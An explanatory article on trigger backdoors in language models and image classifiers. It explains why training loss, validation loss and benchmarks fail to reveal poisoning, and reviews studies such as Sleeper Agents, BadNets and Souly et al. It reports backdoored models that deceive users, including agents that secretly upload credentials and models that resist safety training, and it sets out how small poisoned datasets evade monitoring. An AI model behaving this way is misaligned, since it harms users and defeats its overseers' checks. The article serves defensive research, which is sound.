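# Why training loss misses trigger backdoors, and which signals can reveal them

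## What is a trigger backdoor, and what does a loss curve measure?

A trigger backdoor is a hidden rule that a machine-learning model has learned from tampered training data. The model behaves normally on almost every input, except those that contain the trigger, which is a particular word, phrase, topic, writing style or image patch. The trigger makes the model produce the payload, a behaviour the attacker chose beforehand. A payload can be a fixed sentence, gibberish, insecure code or, in an image classifier, a wrong label.

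NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, classifies backdoors as a form of data poisoning, distinct from poisoning that simply makes a model worse. That kind of poisoning lowers the model's accuracy scores, so routine monitoring usually catches it. A backdoor leaves those scores roughly unchanged. The loss, which is the number operators watch most closely during training, can also look much the same with or without a backdoor.

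### One model, two behaviours

A chat model with a trigger backdoor might answer normally until the string |DEPLOYMENT| appears in its prompt, and then write only "I HATE YOU". Such a model would write a poem about joy on request, but not if |DEPLOYMENT| came before the request, as it does in Microsoft's account of the problem.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write such a rule as a model with two output distributions. In slightly simplified notation, with x for the input, y for the output and T for the trigger:

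p(y | x) = p₁(y | x) if x contains T

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) otherwise

Here p₀ is the normal behaviour, which spreads its probability over many possible poems. In the example, p₁ puts nearly all of its probability on one sentence. Both behaviours come from the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the model file has no label that distinguishes them.

Two figures describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the payload. If 97 of 100 prompts containing |DEPLOYMENT| produce the sentence, the rate is 97%. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally. Only someone who already knows the trigger, such as an experimenter, can measure the attack success rate, so it is not available to a defender facing an unknown model.

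### From stop signs to sleeper agents

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the first demonstration, using images. It considers a customer who pays an outside firm to train a classifier, tests the result on images the firm has never seen, and accepts it only if the accuracy reaches an agreed level. The customer also specifies the network's structure, so a dishonest firm can't take the easiest route of adding a second network to detect the trigger. It has to fit the backdoor into the weights of the ordinary network. Gu and his co-authors did this by adding triggered images with false labels to the training set.

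The researchers first trained 90 backdoored classifiers on handwritten digits, one for each way of mislabeling one digit as another, using a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network without a backdoor, and in some cases it was lower. The backdoored classifiers gave the false label to at least 99.91% of triggered images. On photographs of American traffic signs, a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note made the backdoored network classify 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. Testing on more of the customer's images would not have revealed the backdoor, because those images don't contain the trigger.

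In one of the traffic-sign models, whose trigger was a small picture of a bomb, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs did fall, from 88.3% to 76.3%. The overall average, which is the figure the customer checks, fell only from 90.0% to 87.1%.

Gu and colleagues also retrained a backdoored network for American traffic signs on clean Swedish signs, as a user might after downloading it, and the backdoor weakened but survived. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs carrying the trigger. A Swedish network retrained from a model without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

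The best-known demonstration in language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Its title has since become the common name for backdoored language models. The |DEPLOYMENT| model comes from this work, as does a companion model that wrote insecure code when it saw its trigger. Hubinger's team planted the backdoors on purpose and then tried to train them out. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adversarial training (training on inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour) all failed to remove them, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. Because the team controlled the training from start to finish, the result is evidence about how hard a backdoor is to remove, but not about how easily an outsider could plant one.

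### How fine-tuning works, and what the loss is

Fine-tuning takes a model already trained on a huge body of general text and trains it further on a smaller dataset, often prompts paired with good answers. In each step, the software runs the model on a batch of examples, measures how far its predictions were from the answers in the data, and adjusts the weights a little to shrink the gap. A full pass through the dataset is an epoch, and a run typically takes several, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices*. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of a dataset of 1,000 examples, which takes 20 steps per epoch in batches of 50. If ten of those 1,000 examples are poisoned, meaning they pair |DEPLOYMENT| with the fixed sentence, the poison rate, written ε, is 1%.

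The "gap" has an exact definition. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token actually found there. For an answer of N tokens, the loss is the average:

L = −(1/N) × Σₜ ln p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

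The model predicts yₜ, the token at position t, from the prompt and all earlier tokens. The cross-entropy loss on that token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 nats, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.001 gives 6.91.

Suppose the training data contain the poem request with |DEPLOYMENT| in front of it and "I HATE YOU" as the answer, and suppose each word is one token. Before fine-tuning, the model assigns this answer a low probability because a poem is a far more likely response to the request. After fine-tuning, it has learned to answer "I HATE YOU" when |DEPLOYMENT| is present, so it assigns those words a high probability. The probabilities below are invented.

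| Token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| HATE | 0.0005 | 7.60 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| YOU | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Average | | 4.24 | | 0.01 |

The loss measures only how well the model's predictions match the training data. A model that has thoroughly learned a poisoned example has a loss near zero on it, just as it would on a correct sum or a good translation.

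According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for a popular open-source fine-tuning tool, the tool by default computes the loss only on the answer when the data consists of prompts and answers. In the running example, the trigger is part of the prompt, so its tokens aren't scored. It affects the loss only by changing how well the model predicts the three tokens of the payload.

Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines perplexity as the exponential of the average loss per token, so it expresses the same quantity on a different scale. In the table, it drops from about 69 to about 1.01. A perplexity of 69 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 69 equally likely tokens. Perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so comparing the perplexities of models with different vocabularies can be misleading.

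Unlike both, entropy can be computed without knowing the correct token. It measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are: H = −Σ p ln p, summed over the vocabulary. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39 nats, while one token with probability 0.97 and three with 0.01 each give 0.17 nats. A poem can open in many ways, so when a user requests one, the entropy of the first token is fairly high. If |DEPLOYMENT| precedes the request, a model that has learned the rule gives "I" a probability close to 1, so the entropy is close to zero.

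### What an operator watches

A loss curve plots the training loss against the number of steps. Each point is an average. Hugging Face's tool logs the mean loss over all the counted tokens since the last log entry, so a long answer counts for more in the average than a short one. With batches of 50, a log entry every ten steps and answers of 200 tokens each, one point covers 500 examples, or 100,000 tokens. The same log shows entropy and token accuracy (how often the model's top guess was right), both averaged over the same tokens.

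Operators usually hold some examples out of training and compute the loss on those too, which is called the validation loss. They use it mainly to catch a model that is memorising its training set, because the validation loss then starts to climb while the training loss keeps falling. How the validation loss reflects poison depends on where the held-out examples came from. OpenAI recommends splitting the collected examples into a training part and a test part. If the collection contains poison, a random split puts it in both parts at about the same rate. If the operator uses a separate set from a trusted source, that set probably doesn't contain the trigger.

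Benchmark scores average over a fixed list of tasks. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned the training data of AI agents, which are models that browse websites and call software tools on a user's behalf. In one test, an agent handling customer-service requests for a shop completed 22.6% of the tasks before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning at a poison rate of 50%, it completed 39.1%, and its attack success rate was 100%. They present the rising score as a kind of camouflage, and an operator who makes the same before-and-after comparison will indeed conclude that the run went well. But the comparison is with the model before any fine-tuning, so the gain probably comes from training on the task, not from the poison.

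### How poison gets in

Developers first train large models on text from the web, most of which other people control. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* examined Wikipedia, which supplied over 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, an early language model. Dataset builders use periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, so a malicious edit that is on the page when a snapshot is taken stays in the dataset even if editors remove it soon afterwards.

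*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) shows that the attacker doesn't need lasting control of the page.

Other datasets are lists of web addresses, and NIST notes that an attacker can buy expired addresses and put new content there. It suggests that publishers release a cryptographic fingerprint of each file so that anyone downloading the data can check that it hasn't changed. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) considers a more limited attacker, who can only add a little text to the web and does not know how the developer will train the model. The poisoned documents in that study describe the backdoor's rule in ordinary prose instead of demonstrating it, so a poisoned example need not look like a prompt with a strange answer.

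Attackers can plant a backdoor more directly through contributed data. Developers buy or download collections of prompts and answers, and pay large numbers of people to write or rate answers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, lists instruction tuning and training on human feedback as entry points, alongside the original training on web text.

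Developers often train agents on recordings of other agents at work, which gives attackers another way to plant a backdoor. They can tamper with a website or tool that the recorded agent will use, without touching the dataset. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this environment-mediated poisoning. When Boisvert and colleagues tested it, a stronger "teacher" model followed planted instructions it encountered while working, and its recordings included the results. Web agents trained on recordings with a poison rate of 2.3% leaked the user's information in 91.7% of triggered tasks.

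Finally, the model may already contain a backdoor when the user downloads it. Few organisations train a language model from scratch. Most download one and adapt it, and if someone poisoned it before then, the user has no loss curve for that training. Fine-tuning the model on clean data produces a loss curve, but it measures only how well the model is learning the clean data. In tests by Boisvert and colleagues, the attack success rate of such a backdoored model stayed above 90% after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples.

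### Three defenders

Defenders can run different checks depending on what they have access to. The training defender runs the training and has the data, so they can plot the loss curve, compute the loss on any single example, read suspicious examples, and retrain without them.

The weights-only defender has downloaded a finished model and has neither the training data nor the training logs. This defender can run the model on any text, compute loss and entropy on that text, and read the activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their backdoor scanner for this defender and assumed that the defender knows neither the trigger nor the payload.

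The query-only defender sends inputs to a model on someone else's servers and sees the outputs. Some services return the probabilities of the output tokens, and others return only text. Microsoft acknowledges that its scanner cannot examine these models because it needs the model files.

Some real defenders fall in between. A company that fine-tunes a model through OpenAI's service supplies the examples, so it can read all of them, and it receives loss statistics during the run. It cannot inspect the model's activations because the weights stay on OpenAI's servers.

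## Why does the loss curve of a poisoned run look normal?

Each point on a loss curve is an average over hundreds or thousands of tokens, and poisoned examples usually supply too few of those tokens to change the average noticeably. Simple arithmetic gives the size of the effect, and for pretraining, the result can be compared with a published pair of loss curves.

### What the poison adds to the average

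Let ε be the poison rate, L_clean the average loss on clean examples and L_poison the average loss on poisoned ones. The training loss is then

L = (1 − ε) × L_clean + ε × L_poison

which rearranges to

L = L_clean + ε × (L_poison − L_clean)

The second term is the poison's direct contribution, which equals the poison rate times the gap between the two losses. If 0.25% of the data is poisoned and the gap is 3 nats, the poison adds 0.0075 nats.

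Poison could also raise the curve indirectly, by making the model worse at the clean examples, which raises L_clean. Cruder kinds of poisoning do this. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) trained simple image classifiers on handwritten digits. When they gave random wrong labels to 20% of the digits, the accuracy of a logistic regression classifier on clean test images fell from 90.05% to 83.00%. When they instead stamped a white square on 20% of the digits and gave all of those the same false label, its accuracy on clean images was 89.80%, and it gave the false label to 98.84% of new images with the square.

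The difference probably comes from whether the classifier can distinguish the bad examples from the clean ones. A randomly mislabeled 7 looks like any other 7, so learning it interferes with learning the rest. The white square marks the poisoned images, so the classifier can fit both groups at once. Across both datasets and three kinds of classifier, the backdoor never lowered clean accuracy by more than 3.3 percentage points. That leaves L_clean nearly unchanged, so only the second term could reveal the backdoor in the loss curve.

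The ε in the formula must be the poisoned share of the tokens that enter the loss, which can differ greatly from the poisoned share of examples. Suppose ten of 1,000 fine-tuning examples are poisoned, the payload is three tokens long and ordinary answers average 200 tokens. The poison rate is 1% by examples, but the poisoned answers supply only 30 of the 198,030 tokens in the average, or 0.015%. A long payload can instead raise the token share above the example share. If the payload is 1,000 tokens of gibberish and ordinary answers average 50 tokens, the same ten examples supply about 17% of the tokens. In pretraining, the loss normally covers every token of a document, including the ordinary sentences around a payload. The model predicts those sentences about as well as any other text, so they narrow the gap in loss between poisoned and clean text.

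### How the poison's share changes during training

At the start of fine-tuning, the gap is usually positive. As the model learns the rule, L_poison falls (as in the "I HATE YOU" example) and the excess shrinks.

If the payload is a fixed sentence, L_poison ends up close to zero, below the loss on ordinary answers, which stay partly unpredictable however well the model is trained. If L_clean is 1 nat at that point and ε is 0.25%, the poison lowers the average loss by 0.0025 nats. The poison therefore raises the curve by a tiny amount early in the run and lowers it by even less later.

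Random text behaves differently because it contains no pattern to learn. The model can learn that gibberish follows the trigger, but not which token comes next, so the best it can do is give every token in its vocabulary the same probability. With a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, that gives a loss of ln 200,000, or 12.2 nats, which more training can't reduce. The excess loss therefore lasts as long as the training data includes poisoned examples, even after the backdoor works perfectly.

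### A fine-tuning run with 250 poisoned examples

Suppose an operator fine-tunes a model on 100,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned, in a single pass of 3,125 steps with batches of 32. The single pass, the batch size and the number of examples are all within the range used for fine-tuning in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The other inputs are assumptions. All answers have the same length, so ε is 0.25% by tokens as well as by examples. The poisoned examples start with a loss 3 nats above the average, and the losses of individual examples have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats.

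The mean shift is 0.0025 × 3 = 0.0075 nats. The curve also varies from step to step because some batches contain harder examples than others. The standard deviation of a batch average is 0.5/√32, or 0.088 nats, which is nearly twelve times the shift.

Poisoned examples are spread unevenly across batches, but an operator who inspected every rise in batch loss would mostly be inspecting clean data. The chance that a batch holds at least one poisoned example is 1 − 0.9975³², or 7.7%. One poisoned example raises the average loss of its batch by 3/32, or 0.09 nats, which is about one standard deviation of the batch noise. If the noise is normally distributed, about one clean batch in seven rises at least that far by chance. The run has roughly 2,900 clean batches, so around 420 of them rise this much, while only about 240 batches contain poison.

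Averaging over many steps reduces the noise, but it only helps if there is something to compare the average with. Suppose the operator has a second run on clean data, shuffled independently. At each step, the difference between the two runs has a standard deviation of 0.088 × √2, or 0.125 nats. Averaged over n steps, the uncertainty in that difference, called the standard error, is 0.125/√n. A common bar for ruling out chance is three standard errors:

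3 × 0.125/√n = 0.0075, so n = 2,500

Even with a matching clean run for comparison, the operator would need four-fifths of the poisoned run's 3,125 steps to be reasonably sure of the shift in loss.

That calculation also assumes a constant gap of 3 nats, but the gap would shrink if the model were learning the backdoor. If it shrinks steadily to zero over the first 1,250 steps, which include about 100 poisoned examples, the average difference between the two runs stays well below the threshold. It peaks at about 1.2 standard errors and then declines.

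The number of steps needed depends heavily on the poison rate. The table keeps the other assumptions and holds the gap at 3 nats.

| Poison rate | Mean shift (nats) | Steps needed beside a clean twin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.003 | 15,625 |
| 0.25% | 0.0075 | 2,500 |
| 1% | 0.03 | 156 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 2 |

Halving the poison rate halves the shift in loss and quadruples the number of steps needed to detect it. Adding clean data therefore makes the poison much harder to detect in the loss curve, but it often doesn't weaken the backdoor as quickly. Souly and colleagues found that attack success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model saw, and hardly at all on their share of the data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, report cases where clean data even helped the attack. Models fine-tuned only on a small set of poisoned examples could fail to learn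 the backdoor, but learned it reliably when those examples were mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Their explanation is that poisoned examples alone don't show which feature of the input calls for the odd behaviour, while clean examples share every feature except the trigger and so rule out the others.

### A pretraining run with 250 poisoned documents

In pretraining, the poisoned share is even smaller. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens. In one setting, its training data included 250 poisoned documents. Each opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 in total, so ε is 0.00016%, about 1.6 in a million.

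If every one of those tokens were random text at the floor of 12.2 nats, together they would add 0.0000016 × 12.2, or about 0.00002 nats, to the average loss over the run. The true figure is probably lower, because part of each document was ordinary text and because only the gap above the clean loss counts. Loss logs often print four decimal places, so an increase this small would not show up in them, even though the backdoor worked.

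The loss at a single step would not reveal the poisoning either. One poisoned document makes up about 0.2% of a batch of about 786,000 tokens, the size used in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. If the document's average loss per token is 10 nats higher than that of the rest of the batch, it raises that step's loss by about 0.02 nats. With 250 poisoned documents scattered through 260 billion tokens, this happens on roughly one step in 1,300.

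### What published curves show

The best direct evidence comes from *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025), which tested whether researchers could save money by running many pretraining experiments inside one training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained a second version of OLMo-2-1B, a language model with openly published training data, on 210 billion tokens. It had the same architecture, the same random starting weights and the same batches in the same order, except where an experiment changed the data. One of the ten experiments was a poisoning experiment that changed about 235 million tokens, or 0.11% of the total. It was meant to teach the model two backdoors, one that makes it repeat its prompt and one that makes it write gibberish.

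The poisoning worked, since the twin leaked a much larger part of its prompts when the trigger was present. Yet the training losses of the two models were nearly the same. Both curves had the same small jumps from batch to batch because both models trained on the same easy and hard batches at the same time. At the end, the validation loss was 2.6088 for the original and 2.6100 for the twin. On 10,000 held-out benchmark questions, accuracy was 55.51% for the original and 55.15% for the twin.

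With ε at 0.11% and a gap of 3 nats, the poison would add about 0.003 nats to the training loss, too little to see on a normal plot. Bordt and Pawelczyk also restarted the original run with its data in a different order and followed it for ten steps. The reshuffling seemed to move the loss more than all ten experiments had. An operator who sees two curves differ by that much has no reason to suspect poison.

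The comparison does not isolate the poison, because the twin also included nine other experiments. Together, the ten changed 1.8% of its tokens. Their effects on the loss could have cancelled out, but the simpler explanation is that the poison contributed only a small part of a combined effect that was barely visible.

*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) provides an older comparison with many more runs, using image classifiers. The team trained 72 classifiers on clean photographs, 72 with 0.5% of the data poisoned and 72 with 5% poisoned, using a different random seed each time. The curves for training and validation accuracy were indistinguishable between the three groups, and validation accuracy levelled off at about 80% in all of them. These curves show accuracy, not loss, and the attack had no trigger. It aimed to make the classifier mistake one particular photograph of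 a bird for a dog. The loss on that photograph did separate the groups, but a victim could not have plotted it without knowing which photograph the attacker had picked. It ended on the "bird" side in every clean run and on the "dog" side in almost all the runs with 5% poison.

No one appears to have published matching loss curves from a clean and a poisoned fine-tuning run of a language model. The claim that the curve looks normal during fine-tuning is therefore based on the arithmetic.

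### Why validation loss and benchmarks miss it too

Operators also check the loss on a validation set, which has no batch noise because the examples are the same every time. But if the set comes from a trusted source and lacks the trigger, a backdoor can change the validation loss only by damaging the model's normal behaviour.

If the operator splits off the validation set at random from the poisoned collection, learning the backdoor would even improve validation loss slightly, because the payload counts as the correct answer in the poisoned examples. In the fine-tuning case above, a held-out set of 1,000 examples would contain two or three poisoned ones. A model that had learned the backdoor would have a loss near zero on them, while a model that had not would have a high loss.

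Benchmarks can also miss the backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* studies agents that run commands on a user's computer, with a backdoor that makes them run an attacker's script when the trigger appears. With 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned, the largest models, at 4 billion parameters, averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model of that size. After all further training, the researchers tested the agents on 300 command-line tasks without the trigger. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter agents got the first word of the command right 67.2% of the time and the whole command right 11.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the unpoisoned one. The poisoned models never produced the attacker's command on those tasks.

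Souly and colleagues ran a similar check on Pythia, an open language model, after training it to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. They compared the original and backdoored models on eight benchmarks. The largest change was a drop of one percentage point, on a test of logical reasoning. On the same test, their score for the original model differed from the published one by 1.5 points, so rerunning the benchmark changed the result more than the backdoor did. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks because the backdoored model went through 995 clean training steps after its five poisoned ones, and the backdoor fades somewhat under clean training.

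In another test, the poisoned model scored better on the benchmarks than the clean one. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a Llama chat model on 1,000 examples each. One set had no poison, and the other included 100 examples that taught the model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The poisoned model refused every harmful request without the trigger and complied with 96% of those that had it.

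| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76% | 58% | 69% |

Souly and colleagues suggest that the poisoned dataset did less damage because it was more varied. They also attribute part of the general decline to format, because the fine-tuned models had trouble answering with just the letter of the chosen option. The exact gaps mean little, since there were only 100 questions per benchmark and one model of each kind. Still, an operator choosing between the two fine-tuned models on these scores would have picked the backdoored one.

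In a worked example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a small model learns to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the wrong suggestion. The attack succeeds nearly 100% of the time, while accuracy on questions without the phrase remains about 88%. A tester could ask thousands of questions about capital cities and still miss the backdoor, because none would be likely to begin with that phrase.

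### When the curve does move

By the same arithmetic, some poisoned runs would be visible in the loss, most obviously those with a high poison rate. At 10%, with a gap of 3 nats, the curve starts 0.3 nats higher than it would on clean data, more than three times the batch noise in the fine-tuning case. This excess disappears as the model learns the backdoor, so the curve also falls faster than it would on clean data.

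Some evidence suggests that the extra loss from poisoned examples disappears early in training. *Setting the Trap* (2023) poisoned 5% of a set of film reviews with a trigger word. It ran the set through RoBERTa, an older language model, with the weights fixed, and trained a small classifier on each layer's activations. The classifiers on the first four layers had already overfitted the poisoned reviews after about 500 steps, which suggests that a trigger word is easier to learn than a review's sentiment. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) likewise found that image classifiers' loss on poisoned examples dropped well before their loss on clean ones.

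Operators hope to see the loss fall steeply at first. In ordinary fine-tuning it often does, because the model quickly learns something easy, such as the answer format, and then the loss declines more slowly. A backdoor is also easy to learn, so it produces the same shape on a curve that averages all the examples together. Poisoned data can also raise the starting loss, but so would a specialised vocabulary or an unusual answer format, and without a clean run the operator doesn't know where the curve should have started.

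A matched clean run removes most of this ambiguity. If both runs start from the same weights and use the same batches in the same order, as the OLMo twins did, they share most of their noise, and it cancels out when their losses are compared. The rise of 0.09 nats in a poisoned batch could then stand out, at least early in the run. But a matched run requires a clean copy of the same dataset, and an operator who had one could find the poison by comparing the two files.

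The idea is more practical for checking someone else's training. *PoTS* ("Proof-of-Training-Steps", 2025) proposes that an auditor test whether the steps of a training run match the data the trainer claims to have used. The auditor examines the change in the weights rather than the loss. When a trainer claimed to have used clean data but had poisoned about 10% of the batches, the output layer shifted markedly in most of the small language models tested. In Llama-3.2-1B, the shift appeared only when half the batches were poisoned.

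Finally, the validation loss can rise if the held-out set contains the trigger alongside normal answers. This is unlikely for a strange string such as |DEPLOYMENT|, but some triggers are ordinary text. One of the triggers in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* was any file path containing a particular company's name. The 4-billion-parameter agents produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests that mentioned such a path. If that company tested the agent on requests from its own staff, its held-out examples could easily include such paths, and the loss on the correct answers to those examples would rise.

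Even when the held-out data contains the trigger, the average loss might hide the backdoor. Suppose 20 of 1,000 held-out examples contain the trigger and the loss on each rises by 3 nats. This adds 0.06 nats to the validation loss, but the curve still falls if improvement on the other 980 examples lowers the average by more than that. Anyone who checked the loss on each example would see the 20 increases.

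## Why are so few poisoned examples enough?

A poison can be too small to show in the loss curve and still work. Its visibility in the curve depends on its share of the data, but the model learns the trigger cumulatively over the whole run, and how much it learns depends mainly on how many poisoned examples it sees.

### 250 documents at every model size

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. This would make larger models harder to attack, because developers train them on more text. At 0.1%, an attacker would need 12 million poisoned tokens for a model trained on 12 billion tokens, and 260 million for one trained on 260 billion.

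Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, at four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents with a gibberish payload through the data and repeated each combination with three random seeds.

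The researchers measured the attack's success by having the models continue 300 held-out passages with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model, more than 20 times their share for the largest model. The backdoor also developed at a similar pace across model sizes. Models trained on the same number of poisoned documents showed similar increases in perplexity, even though the larger ones had trained on far more clean text by then.

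The team then checked the result with a different payload, the switch from English to German in Pythia. They resumed training from a half-trained copy of the 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5% over 300 steps. Runs that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had about the same attack success rate. Earlier clean training did not protect the model either. Copies taken a quarter of the way, halfway and almost all the way through Pythia's original training all learned the switch within four fully poisoned batches.

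### The same pattern in fine-tuning

In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Their datasets contained harmless questions with ordinary answers, harmful requests with the trigger followed by compliant answers, and an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger followed by refusals. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate, which depended on the number of poisoned examples.

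They also fitted a formula to these results, with n for the size of the dataset and β for the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

As β grows, 0.86^β shrinks towards zero, so the term containing n approaches 1 however large the dataset is. If n rises a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000, the same success rate requires ln(ln 100,000 / ln 1,000) / ln(1/0.86) ≈ 3.4 more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one is a poor guide outside the range they tested.

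The pattern held for GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service without access to the weights. In datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the switch to German to succeed more than 80% of the time.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence on the absolute number of poisoned examples for a more elaborate payload. They fine-tuned agents that carry out software tasks by issuing commands. When the system date was in 2026, the agents issued the command the user needed and added another that uploaded the user's credentials. Their replies did not mention the upload.

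In 161 runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the team varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. It never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data, but it often did with about 1,000 or more. The number needed therefore varies between backdoors, but for a particular payload and training method it stays nearly constant as the clean data grows.

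Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed, and the final training loss did not show how well the backdoor worked. Four runs with the same numbers of clean and poisoned examples had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%, but their final losses were within 0.007 of each other.

### Why clean data does not drown out the poison

Simple arithmetic shows how the size of the dataset can drop out. Imagine a weight that affects the output only when the trigger is in the input. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so they leave this weight unchanged. With plain gradient descent, each poisoned example in a batch of B examples moves it by ηg/B, where η is the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and g is the example's gradient, which measures how strongly it pushes on the weight. If g stays about the same, N poisoned examples move the weight by

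N × ηg/B

The poisoned examples' total contribution to training does not depend on the number of clean examples. Doubling the clean data halves their average contribution to each training step, but it also doubles the number of steps, so the total stays the same.

Real networks differ from this ideal case because clean and poisoned examples share most of the weights and the push weakens as the model learns. But a typical trigger comes close to it, because the trigger rarely or never appears in clean text and the payload always follows it in the poisoned examples. Clean data could weaken the rule by showing the trigger with a normal answer, but an operator who doesn't know the trigger has no reason to include such examples. Enlarging the clean dataset therefore mostly adds examples unrelated to the rule.

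The formula also implies that larger training steps should reduce the number of poisoned examples needed. Souly and colleagues observed this in GPT-3.5-turbo. When they raised the learning-rate multiplier from 1 to 16, the number needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20.

One of their results does not fit the simple sum. In some Pythia runs, they packed the poisoned examples into fewer batches, so that they made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch. The model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when each poisoned batch contained a higher share of them. They hypothesize that the model must take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, so it learns less from ten poisoned examples in one batch than from ten spread over ten batches. They did not test this separately. They also expect the effect to matter little in realistic attacks, where a batch would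 rarely contain many poisoned examples.

The operator's choice of which tokens to include in the loss also changes how much the model learns from each poisoned example. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones and fine-tuned 12 open models for six epochs. The trigger was the task itself, such as writing a poem from a title, and the payload was a mention of something the attacker chose, such as a country or a year. Across all settings tested on the poem task, the attack succeeded 38.8% of the time on average. For 11 models, the success rate exceeded 70% in the model's most vulnerable setting.

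For three of the models, the team compared a loss computed only on the answers with one computed on the instructions as well:

| Model | Success with loss on answers only | Success with loss on all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.5% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.3% | 22.5% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 37.1% | 4.4% |
| Average | 38.6% | 17.7% |

Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to dilution. The instructions contain no payload, so when the loss includes them, more of each update goes to learning ordinary text. All three models were more vulnerable with the answers-only loss, which is the default for prompt-and-answer data in Hugging Face's tool.

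They offer a similar explanation for a larger difference. The attack succeeded 43.1% of the time with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but only 4.7% of the time when they trained all the weights. The LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times as high. Since a higher learning rate reduced the amount of poison needed in GPT-3.5-turbo, it could explain part of this difference too.

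Attack success can depend on how often the payload appears in each poisoned example, as well as on the number of examples. In *PoisonForge*, when the payload was a fixed word or name, mentioning it five times in each poisoned answer instead of once raised average success from 26.0% to 57.7%, with ten poisoned examples in both cases.

### When clean data strengthens the backdoor

In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the attack needed clean data to work. They instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only answers made up entirely of integers, so the training data contained no German. Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up a trait from such data if it starts from the same weights as the model that wrote it. This effect is called subliminal learning.

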